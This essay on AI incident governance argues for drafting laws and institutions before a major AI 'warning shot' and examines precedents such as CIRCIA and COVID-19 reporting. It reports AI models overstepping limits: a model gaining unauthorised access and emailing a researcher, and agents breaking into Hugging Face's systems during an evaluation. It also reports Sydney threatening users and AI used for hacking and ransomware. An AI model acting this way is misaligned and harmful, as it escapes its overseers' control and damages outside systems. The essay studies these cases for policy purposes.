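# Preparing AI incident governance before a major warning shot, and making it last

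## What is an AI warning shot, and what does it mean to prepare for one?

AI incident governance is the laws, institutions and routines that governments and companies use to detect when an AI system has gone wrong, establish why, limit the damage and change the rules. The field is young enough that *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still called "AI incident" an emerging term (Perset and Aranda, 2024). Much of the field's writing is about timing, because legislatures seldom act on a danger that nobody has seen, and the attention that follows a shock soon moves elsewhere. A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to change what the public and governments believe about the danger, but small enough to recover from. Preparing for one means having reporting duties, expert bodies, emergency plans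 and draft laws ready before it happens.

AI warning shots are commonly compared to a nuclear accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident led the United States to overhaul its regulation of nuclear plants. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some AI security experts had long thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move policymakers to act.

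### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several cases, including a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A near miss is an event that did no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company realised this after a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. The email harmed nobody, but the same access might have done harm if the model had used it on a stranger's systems.

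Writers disagree on whether a near miss is an incident. Perset and Aranda reserve the term for events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They class near misses as "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to such harm. They also define two more severe categories, the serious incident and the disaster. A disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents. They use "hazard" to mean a flaw in a system, which becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world and may then lead to either kind of incident.

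*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition of an incident determines what people monitor, report and investigate. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI, so the available record over-represents failures that have already hurt someone. Lawmakers in the EU and in US states define incidents differently.

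### What counts as a warning shot

The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference page on an effective altruism discussion site, uses the term most narrowly, to mean a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more worried about the next catastrophe. It uses the looser term "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book. A "fire alarm" is a warning sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, so that people recognize the danger and know that everyone else does too.

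Most people who spoke of warning shots in 2026 meant something closer to a warning sign. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. The immediate consequences were limited, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a warning shot, meaning evidence of what capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that he too considered it a clear warning shot.

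The dispute is over whether a warning shot needs visible harm or only evidence of danger. Visible harm is hard to explain away, while evidence has to be interpreted by people with their own interests. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and that the panic came from journalists and researchers uncritically accepting the industry's account of how powerful its products are. Kahn and Forlini note the same suspicion, that a developer admitting its model hacked another company unaided is also partly promoting the model. But anyone who insists on visible harm has to accept that the first unmistakable signal may be too large to recover from. Higgins's objection is also weaker than it looks, because agents can be both poorly restricted and capable, and governments can reasonably worry about a developer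 that cannot contain what it tests.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, treats as an open question which warning shots would matter to which decision makers, because people read the same evidence differently. If a warning shot is an event that changes beliefs, nobody can be sure one has happened until governments have reacted or failed to react, so a statute cannot use a warning shot as a trigger. Lawmakers have to name events that an official can check, such as a death, the theft of a model or an agent that has escaped its test environment.

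### Why an incident is not enough

A policy window is a short period after a shock in which measures that were politically impossible can pass. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* set out what scholars now call the Multiple Streams Framework. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of how governments make policy when there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to think require action. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have developed and debated, often for years. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. A window is a brief chance for someone to join the three. An incident mainly affects the problem stream.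 It draws legislators' attention to a danger, but someone still has to draft a bill, estimate its cost and find the votes. The incident may also sway the public mood for some weeks, but it leaves the same committee chairs and lobbyists in place.

Pre-positioning means drafting laws, building institutions and agreeing on plans before the crisis that would make them politically possible. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills, which UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes. The AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the breach, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require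 risk management, independent audits and incident reporting, and it built on a discussion draft that had been public since June. That draft is a small example of pre-positioning, because two days is far too short to design a system of independent audits from nothing, though both bills still had a long way to go before passing.

The politics stream had been moving for other reasons. Kahn and Forlini write that the Trump administration took office intent on dismantling existing AI regulation, and that its attitude began to shift in April 2026, when the hacking abilities of Mythos alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told them that the Hugging Face breach might not prompt regulation on its own, but that American regulators had by then had several such shocks. On that view, the combined effect of several shocks can open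 a policy window, as a single shock can.

### Who does the preparing, and what they prepare

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, hold nearly all the first-hand evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three similar incidents that nobody outside the company had known about. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, receive the reports the law requires. AI safety institutes, the first of which was Britain's, are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that test models or examine failures, usually with the developer's consent.

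Together, these bodies need to prepare to detect an incident, investigate it, respond to it, and pass rules afterwards. A country can be good at one of these jobs but unable to do another.

Incidents are hard to detect because the signs are scattered among developers, cloud providers, the businesses that build on a model and the people it affects. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events that the mandate does not cover, and an easy way for the public to report.

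An investigation depends on the records that were kept. Sidhu and colleagues want records of what the agents did, what permissions they had, who approved the deployment, and which risks the approvers assumed they could ignore. CSET proposes that an independent agency do the investigating. The main difficulty is that a company that expects a fine has little reason to report its mistakes voluntarily. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides, and concluded that systems built both to learn from failures and to punish them are rare. They suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two separate systems.

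In a set of slides, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes incident response from reporting. A report is a formal notice that goes one way, usually from a company to an authority, after the event. Response means containing the incident and recovering from it in real time, with information passing in several directions. A duty to report within a set number of days does not stop an AI agent that is still running. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a lot about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once control is lost. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and strengthening infrastructure and institutions so that a failure of containment is survivable. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds the protection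 of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. That is sensible because a developer can shut down its own servers but not a copy running on someone else's.

The rules that follow a warning shot also need preparing. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis, and that international bodies should keep ready-made tools for particular situations so they can respond without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. It concedes that the use of these tools would still depend on political will at the time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) emphasizes policymakers' awareness and speed, because nobody knows which of the feared scenarios will occur. The two approaches are somewhat in tension, because a detailed draft is quick to pass if the expected accident happens but may be useless if a different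 one does.

### Durability

A measure has to last as well as pass. Durability is its ability to keep working after attention fades, budgets change and governments turn over, and it is easiest to understand by looking at what makes measures fail.

The first problem after an incident is usually that attention fades. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group (labelled GTG-1002) had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages. Within a month the urgency had gone, according to the August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, and the largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

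Governments often respond to a crisis with emergency powers that have an end date. Unless a legislature renews those powers or writes them into ordinary law, any measures that depend on them end on that date too. Funding cuts are less visible, because an institute may keep its name and legal duties while losing the engineers who could test a model. Outsiders may not notice the loss until the next incident.

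A new government can reverse a measure outright, most easily one that rests on an executive order. In 2023 President Biden ordered frontier developers to share their safety test results with the federal government, and his successor rescinded the order. Finally, a rule can remain in force but become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that classifies incidents by technical method. If it had been designed before the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it would now put most incidents under "other". Wallich made a similar complaint to Kahn and Forlini, that most existing AI regulation does not cover models that developers run only internally.

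Protecting a measure against one of these threats can expose it to another. A detailed statute is more likely than an executive order to survive a change of president, but it is slower to amend when the technology changes. A sunset clause forces legislators to review a rule, but it also gives them an opportunity to drop it.

### After the small warnings

GTG-1002 was the first in a series of incidents. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. On July 1, the security firm Sysdig described what it believed was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three cases came next, followed by another from Meta on August 6.

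The breach at Hugging Face drew wide public attention, while the Mexican thefts, which did far more damage, did not. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes much of the difference to presentation. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly said that their incidents mattered, whereas Anthropic had placed the Mythos escapes deep in a 244-page technical document, and the details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security firms. This explanation is a suspicion based on a handful of cases, and the essay acknowledges that OpenAI's model had done something new by finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. But if the suspicion is even partly right, public alarm is a poor guide to severity, and someone other than the developers needs the standing to say that an incident is serious.

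Booth writes that the result could have been much worse if agents had behaved the same way inside a hospital or a power grid. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI agents. Governments have already had small warnings, but they can still prepare for a larger one, which would interrupt services that people depend on and leave officials days, perhaps hours, to decide what to do.

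## Does having a policy ready before a crisis change what follows?

Laws passed soon after a shock often contain ideas much older than the shock. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm concludes that proposals already written, and people legislators already trusted, determine almost all the content of crisis legislation. If so, starting to draft AI rules after a serious accident would be too late. The precedents give gabsherm's claim some support, although the best documented of the laws prepared in advance took 15 months to pass and has not yet bound any private company.

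### Surveillance powers after September 11

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act widened the US government's powers to monitor communications and collect records. According to gabsherm, the core of the act came from earlier surveillance proposals for which there had not been enough political will. In 2000, for example, the Clinton administration had asked Congress to extend the law on pen registers, devices that record which numbers a telephone line dials, to cover internet traffic. Congress let the proposal drop, then enacted a version of it in the PATRIOT Act.

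The Patriot Act's later history is a reason not to treat speed and durability as marks of success. Congress had put expiry dates on 16 of the act's surveillance provisions, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the two that stayed temporary, section 215, became the legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Most of the public learned of this only in 2013, and Congress ended the practice in 2015. Officials had their proposals ready in 2001, but the act passed about six weeks after the attacks, so everyone else had little time to examine them.

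### The Solarium Commission and CIRCIA

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to develop a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks. The commission's March 2020 report opens with an imagined bill whose drafters stop partway through because the catastrophe has already happened and they think they are too late. The report made 82 recommendations, and later papers brought the total to 116. Many came with model legislative language, according to the *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (2022) by CSC 2.0, the commission's successor project. A congressional office could therefore introduce them with little further work. WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* carries the 2020 announcement that the legislative proposals were finished.

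One of those bills would have made companies report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The version in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) limited the duty to incidents that compromised sensitive information, disrupted a company's business or looked like the work of a foreign state. It also barred governments from using the reports to regulate or penalise companies.

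In December 2020, nine months after the commission's report, the SolarWinds hack became public. Hackers backed by the Russian government had compromised at least nine federal agencies and 100 private organisations, as The Hill's *Language requiring companies to report cyberattacks left out of defense bill* recounts. The prepared bill suited this crisis because much of the difficulty was that the government didn't know who had been hit. In May 2021 the Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, called the commission's recommendations a "commendable starting point" for legislation. The same month, a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused petrol shortages in parts of the South and the East Coast.

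Congress still failed to pass a reporting law that year. Supporters had planned to attach one to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers, Industry Stunned Incident Reporting Cut From NDAA* traces the failure partly to a disagreement over how the Senate should handle amendments. More drafting beforehand would not have resolved that disagreement. Bennie Thompson and Yvette Clarke, two House Democrats who had worked on the measure, told The Hill that "the clock ran out" and blamed the Senate's Republican leaders.

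The law passed three months later, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Senate unanimously approved a package containing it on March 1, 2022, and President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on March 15 as part of a spending bill. Holland & Knight's *Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Critical Infrastructure Sectors Signed into Law* (2022) attributes its passage to fear that Russia would retaliate for the American response to the invasion, and to a year of ransomware attacks that directly affected the public. gabsherm's account of CIRCIA as a product of SolarWinds and the commission's report therefore leaves out two further shocks and one failed attempt. The commission's influence is still visible in the wording, because CIRCIA also restricts governments, with an exception, from using the reports against the companies that file them. According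 to EDUCAUSE Review's *Good News on Cyber Incident Reporting Bill*, the version that failed in 2021 would have covered universities, while CIRCIA applies only to established critical infrastructure sectors.

CIRCIA gives those companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but neither deadline applies until CISA issues a rule defining the companies and incidents it covers. Congress told the agency to propose a rule by March 2024 and finish it within 18 months, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that a funding lapse at its parent department then delayed meetings with industry.

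The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), it was still there on November 10, and only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA until it takes effect. The government has not published the final text. A second Wiley article, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, encouraged companies to use the review to press their objections on scope, deadlines and overlap with other reporting laws. Nearly six years after SolarWinds, industry and government are still arguing over questions that the commission tried to answer in its 2020 draft.

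*2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) nevertheless counts the reporting law as fully implemented, because it scores a law as implemented once it passes. Even on that generous measure, only 35% of the original 82 recommendations were fully implemented in October 2025, down from 48% a year earlier. gabsherm puts the figure at roughly 80%, which matches the 2024 count only if that count includes recommendations that were nearly finished.

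Within the year, nearly a quarter of the completed recommendations no longer counted as complete. The director of national intelligence closed a centre for analysing cyber threats, CISA lost nearly a third of its staff, and a 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information expired during a government shutdown. Ma concludes that implementation "does not guarantee institutional durability".

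Some of the commission's biggest successes did not need a crisis. The defence bill for 2021 created the post of National Cyber Director and a joint planning office, and let CISA use subpoenas to find the owners of vulnerable systems. Both chambers passed the bill days before the SolarWinds hack became public. For these measures, it was enough that some commissioners were members of Congress and that the commission could attach its proposals to a yearly bill.

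### The hydrofluorocarbon amendment

Preparing an international agreement is harder, because governments that may never agree have to negotiate the draft. Chatham House proposes that they write "off-the-shelf" agreements in quiet times and adopt them when a crisis or a change of opinion allows it. Its main example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

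Manufacturers had replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed an amendment to cut HFC use, and they resubmitted it in the following years while India, China and others resisted. Countries adopted a version in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and it took effect in 2019. Chatham House credits the existing draft with speeding up the final agreement. It also credits informal talks in which delegates could explore ideas without committing their governments.

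The Kigali Amendment followed years of diplomacy that weakened opposition, not a disaster. The case therefore shows that a draft can be useful when politics changes, but it is little evidence of what happens after a shock. The negotiators also had a working treaty to amend, with regular meetings and a fund that helped poorer countries comply, and AI has no equivalent.

The original Montreal Protocol is closer to what advocates of preparing policies in advance have in mind. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that committed them to cooperate but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol followed in September 1987. By then DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped opposing international limits,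 and substitutes were expected soon. Companies and governments that want the most capable AI model have no comparable substitute.

Chatham House says an off-the-shelf agreement on AI would work only if states settled its scope, main obligations and technical language in advance, and agreed in general terms on how to handle enforcement. The rest should come in modules, so that governments could choose the parts that suited the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies should be ready to monitor compliance, since building a new one would use up the time saved by drafting the agreement early. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to AI-caused market shocks without a new treaty.

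The proposal is weak on enforcement. Chatham House wants drafting to proceed while governments put off the hardest questions, including who pays and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until they approve the text. This makes it easier to start but leaves the most difficult bargaining for the crisis itself. A modular draft would still save weeks of work on definitions and procedures, but governments that disagreed about inspections before an accident could easily still disagree afterwards.

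### ChatGPT as a shock

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had about 100 million users within two months. The release was a demonstration of ability, not an accident, but it made governments that had paid little attention to AI take notice. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, acknowledging that advanced models might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and other countries followed. The declaration contained no binding commitments, and the process has not since produced a binding international agreement on the dangers of frontier models.

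Binding rules did appear where drafting had started earlier. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to a bill already before them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had begun work on an AI convention before ChatGPT appeared and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on building dangerous models.

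This pattern fits the case for preparing policy before a crisis, with one large reservation. Even if a treaty on frontier models had been ready in 2023, it might have attracted few signatories, because the product that alarmed governments also persuaded them that AI was worth competing for. Institutes were comparatively easy to agree on because a country could create one without asking a rival to do anything.

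### Whether to count on a warning shot

Some people who worry about AI think talk of warning shots does harm. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) describes a fantasy in which a small disaster persuades the public so that campaigners don't have to. Elmore expects most potential warning shots to end in confusion. In one imagined case, people die, AI's role is unclear, and the country ends up discussing end-of-life care. The next time something similar happens, people worry less because they have heard it before. On this account, a warning shot works only if the public immediately understands how the harm connects to the danger.

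The essayist Gwern argues that calling something a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". Gwern was writing about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, and says another observer of the same behaviour will see a minor bug that the company can easily patch.

These are good arguments against waiting but much weaker ones against preparing, because Elmore's remedy, explaining the danger to people before anything happens, is itself preparation. gabsherm similarly recommends circulating clear descriptions of the problem in advance, so that industry talking points do not fill the gap after an accident. A reply to Elmore's post suggests that campaigners should instead hope for "windows of opportunity", meaning any time when policymakers are unusually attentive, such as during the passage of an annual defence bill. Having a plan for the day after an accident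 could still make people less insistent on preventing one, and none of the precedents helps us judge how large that effect is.

A more serious possibility is that no warning comes before an irreversible disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* starts from the view that using today's knowledge to build AI more intelligent than all humans would kill everyone. It favours an immediate halt, and notes that many others are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms of current systems look so unlike the harms it predicts. For anyone who accepts that view, preparing for a later opportunity takes time away from stopping development now.

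*Preparing for a warning shot* replies, with moderate confidence, that the old assumption of no warning has weakened. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and progress may be gradual enough for a misaligned system to fail in public before it can do irreversible damage. The incidents of 2026 support this, but only for small warnings. The risk that no warning comes also matters more for some preparations than for others. A treaty drafted in advance is useless if no crisis creates the chance to adopt it, whereas a reporting duty or a testing institute starts producing information as soon as it exists.

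### Who is ready when the window opens

A crisis gives an advantage to whoever has a proposal ready, whether or not the proposal is good. The PATRIOT Act is a cautionary example. In AI, the companies that future rules would bind are the best prepared. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. Meanwhile, several public bodies that once brought independent expertise into government have shrunk or closed. The government dissolved one of them, the Cyber Safety Review Board, while the board was in the middle of an investigation.

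The companies' advantage is a reason for other groups to prepare too, since staying out would leave the companies unopposed. But it also limits what those groups can expect to gain. In all the cases gabsherm describes, the legislation that passed came from people with relationships inside government, which outside groups take years to build. The competition also continues after a law passes. Mascellino reports that many comments on CISA's proposed rule asked for a narrower scope and lighter duties. Companies can keep lawyers working on such a rule long after the public has forgotten the hack.

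Publishing drafts early gives some protection against flawed laws. The Solarium Commission's bills were public for months before SolarWinds, so opponents had time to find flaws. Expiry dates give limited protection because Congress can remove them, as it did for most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers at the first review.

### Prepared policies that went nowhere

People who argue for preparing policies before a crisis usually start with a law that passed and look for an earlier draft. Nearly every law has one, so this method will almost always find preparation behind success, and it misses the drafts that nobody used. The Solarium Commission's list is unusually helpful because the commission published it before the shock, so it also includes the proposals that failed.

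The commission's book of proposals places the reporting bill next to another amendment to the pen register law, this time to let companies with enough expertise do more to trace their attackers. Both bills were complete and available during the same run of cyberattacks. Congress passed a reporting law but has not acted on the amendment, according to Ma. Nor has it passed a national law on notifying people of data breaches, or gathered responsibility for cybersecurity into a single committee in each chamber, which would take power from the committees that have it now. The lowest category in Ma's scoring is for recommendations that will probably not move soon but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". Several crises have occurred since the commission wrote its recommendations.

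Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping them. Negotiators could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating, and the agency had 25 more years of experience by then, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Fallout from Chernobyl had crossed Europe before the Soviet Union told its neighbours anything, which exposed a specific gap that a treaty could fill. Governments saw no equally urgent gap after Fukushima.

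These comparisons suggest that having a draft ready is not enough. Whether a draft is necessary is harder to tell, because nobody has counted the crises for which no proposal existed, and legislatures can sometimes write a law quickly without one. There is better evidence that an existing proposal shapes what the law says. Congress had seen the pen register proposal before 2001 and the limits on using incident reports before 2022, and in each case it enacted something close to what it had seen. A group that wants an AI law to protect companies that report incidents, or to cover models that developers run only internally, therefore has good reason to draft the clause now. Having the clause ready will not provide engineers for CISA's successors or ensure that an implementing rule is finished on time.

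## Which measures built during COVID-19 lasted, and why did others lapse?

COVID-19 gave the US government an unusually long policy window, and federal agencies used it to build reporting systems, offices and laboratory networks. Some of these depended on the public health emergency that the health secretary declared in January 2020 and kept renewing until May 11, 2023. Others depended on ordinary statutes, presidential decisions or a single large grant of money. The emergency ended more than three years ago, so we can now compare how well each kind of measure lasted.

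### Hospital reporting

In early 2020, federal officials did not know how many COVID-19 patients were in American hospitals. ArcaMax's *Hospitals no longer must report COVID data to CDC, spotlighting clunky system* describes how officials in Albany, Georgia, which had one of the world's largest outbreaks relative to its population, were desperate to learn how far the virus had spread. The government at first asked hospitals to report their figures voluntarily.

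On September 2, 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) made COVID-19 reporting compulsory for hospitals. CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and it added reporting to the "conditions of participation" that a hospital must meet for Medicare to pay it. According to The Hospitalist, a hospital that refused could lose its place in Medicare, and few hospitals could survive without that income. CMS did not need a new act of Congress, because older law already let it set conditions for patients' health and safety.

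The 2020 rule applied only during the public health emergency, and it let the health secretary decide what hospitals had to report and how often. In August 2022 CMS extended the requirement beyond the emergency, until April 30, 2024, unless the secretary ended it sooner. The extension kept hospitals reporting through May 2023, when several other federal reporting duties ended, but it did not make the requirement permanent.

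The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024) announced that from May 1, 2024, hospitals no longer had to send the agency data on respiratory infections, bed capacity or supplies. The agency strongly encouraged hospitals to continue voluntarily and left the reporting software running. Few people outside public health had much reason to object, because weekly COVID-19 admissions had just fallen to a record low of 5,615, less than 4% of the January 2022 peak, according to the local television station KERO. An expiry date set years ahead can easily fall in a quiet period, when the public sees the least need for the data.

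The country lost its national count of people entering hospital with COVID-19. According to Healthcare Purchasing News, the CDC switched its main COVID-19 page to admission rates per 100,000 people from COVID-NET, a surveillance network that covers roughly a tenth of the population. Such a sample can show whether admissions are rising nationally, but not which hospitals are running out of beds. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute because the hospitals that stop reporting may differ from those that continue. The gap began weeks after officials found bird flu in American dairy cattle. It lasted six months and included a large summer wave, when the CDC rated the level of virus in the country's wastewater "very high".

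CMS had proposed a replacement in April 2024. But it put the proposal in its annual rule on hospital payments, which comes out in draft in the spring and in final form in August, so the old requirement expired while the public was still commenting on the new one.

The agency published the final rule on August 28, and the new duty began on November 1. Becker's Hospital Review describes it as reinstating some of the requirements that had been voluntary since May. Hospitals must report:

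- confirmed cases of COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) among their patients;
- how many beds they have and how many are occupied;
- limited information about patients, including their age.

In a memo, CMS told hospitals to submit figures for each day of the previous week by Tuesday night, and offered a second method in response to public comments. Psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals do not have to report weekly. CMS checks compliance against monthly CDC reports, according to the American Hospital Association (2024).

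The permanent reporting duty is narrower than the emergency one, which also covered supplies, but it can expand. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Updates Reporting Requirements for Acute Respiratory Illness* notes that hospitals must report additional information during a declared national, state or local emergency involving an acute infectious illness. Because CMS has already put this requirement into regulation, officials will not have to start with a voluntary request, as they did in 2020.

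Hospitals objected to the method more than the purpose. In *Hospitals push back on new rules to report capacity, COVID data* (Becker's Hospital Review), Akin Demehin of the American Hospital Association accepts that the data may be useful, but calls a condition of participation "needlessly heavy-handed" and argues that it departs from what such conditions are for. The Federation of American Hospitals asked CMS to delay enforcement and reconsider voluntary reporting. Their complaint has some merit, since exclusion from Medicare is an extreme penalty for a late report. However, the CDC had relied on voluntary reports for the previous six months, and on its own front page it had replaced them with a sample.

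CMS could have avoided the gap, as it did for nursing homes. Their reporting duty was due to expire on December 31, 2024, after an earlier extension. The law firm Hall Render (2024) reports that CMS received 73 comments on its proposal and then, about two months before the deadline, made the duty indefinite and added influenza and RSV. CMS used the same kind of legal power in both cases, but finished only the nursing home rule in time.

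Hospitals kept reporting after the presidency changed hands in January 2025. The 2024 requirement has no end date, so CMS would need another round of rulemaking to remove it.

### Laboratory results

The CARES Act, the relief law passed in March 2020, required every laboratory testing for COVID-19 to report its results to the government. CMS also added a reporting requirement to the federal rules for laboratories. Both requirements depended on the emergency declaration. CDC's *COVID-19 Laboratory Reporting Requirements Update* (2023) told laboratories that both would end with it on May 11, 2023, and that they should check whether their state still required reports.

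CMS could not extend this duty as it had the hospital one. According to the California Hospital Association's summary of CMS guidance, the agency could require COVID-19 test results only until the emergency ended. Because Congress had set that limit, only Congress could change it.

The main data lost were negative test results. In talking points prepared before the change, the CDC (2023) said state and local law might still require laboratories and doctors to report positive cases. Negative results matter because the share of tests that come back positive helps distinguish a real rise in infections from a rise in testing. If positive results and the number of tests both double, the virus may not be spreading any faster. The CDC also expected information to arrive later in some places, because case reports often lag behind test reports.

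On the same day, according to the Network for Public Health Law, the CDC stopped publishing weekly national totals of cases and deaths compiled from state reports and websites. It also dropped its local ratings of COVID-19 risk, which had depended on the case counts. Many state and local authorities had already stopped publishing the underlying numbers. The CDC still received vaccination data, but only from states, territories and cities that had signed agreements to share it.

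The CDC could still follow the epidemic through the share of positive tests from a group of laboratories that report voluntarily, and through death certificates, a system much older than the pandemic. The loss therefore did less damage than the gap in hospital reporting, when there was no good substitute for data on beds. But it has been harder to reverse, because the CARES Act tied the reporting duty specifically to the COVID-19 declaration. A declaration for a new disease would not revive it, so at the start of another pandemic the federal government would again depend on state reporting laws until Congress acted.

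### The White House pandemic office

In 2018 the first Trump administration disbanded the pandemic team at the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy. A presidential decision had created the team, so the administration could end it without Congress. After COVID-19, Congress tried to give the team's successor a stronger legal basis. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law in December 2022, created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) inside the White House to coordinate federal agencies.

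The office opened in 2023 and for a time did much of what Congress had intended. Goodman reports in *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* that it had about 20 staff and held regular meetings where agencies shared their plans for bird flu. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts peak staffing at 15. The staff also wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks and helped complete government policy on biological threats.

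When the presidency changed in January 2025, the Biden administration's staff left and the new administration did not replace them. Gerald Parker, whom it had appointed to lead OPPR, resigned in mid-2025, and the office was then empty for about a year. The law had not changed, so in a sense Congress had protected the office from being abolished but not from being left empty. Think Global Health called the office "effectively abandoned".

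The White House told NOTUS that three of its policy councils were jointly handling pandemic preparedness. That can be a reasonable arrangement, since the work does not depend on having an office with a particular name, but one unfinished policy suggests that capacity had fallen. In 2025 President Trump ordered a pause on some research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave officials deadlines of up to 180 days to produce new guidelines. More than a year later, they had not released the guidelines. One former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

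In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner to lead OPPR. She was on loan from the health department and was OPPR's only official, although the National Security Council also appointed an experienced epidemiologist, Rachel Idowu. Former officials praised both appointments but told NOTUS that two people could not do the work of a full staff. The old playbook survived because OPPR's departing staff passed it to the National Security Council, but nobody NOTUS interviewed could say how closely the new administration was following it.

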